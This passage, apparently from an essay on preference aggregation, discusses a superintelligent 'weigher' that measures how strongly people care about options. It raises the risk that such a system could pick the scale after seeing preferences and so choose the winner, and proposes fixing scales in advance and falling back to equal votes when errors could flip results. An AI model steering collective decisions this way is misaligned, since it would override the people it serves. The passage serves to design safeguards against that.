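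The weigher could also influence the result by choosing the scale. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, Y won when their preferences were scaled to have equal ranges, and X won when they were scaled to have equal variances, although their preferences were the same both times. A weigher that could choose the scale after seeing everyone's preferences could therefore often choose the winner. To prevent this, people should fix the scale, and the list of options and probabilities it depends on, before the superintelligence measures anything.

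The weigher could also make an honest mistake about how much people care, and their votes would not reveal it. Comparing measurements of the same people from separate systems could help, but systems trained on similar data might make the same mistake. Another precaution is to use the weights only when a plausible error would not change the result, and otherwise to count everyone's vote equally. In the running example, B would still win by 80 to 60 if the forty's intensity were a third lower than estimated. An error of that size would reverse a lead of 64 to 60, so the decision would go to an ordinary vote.
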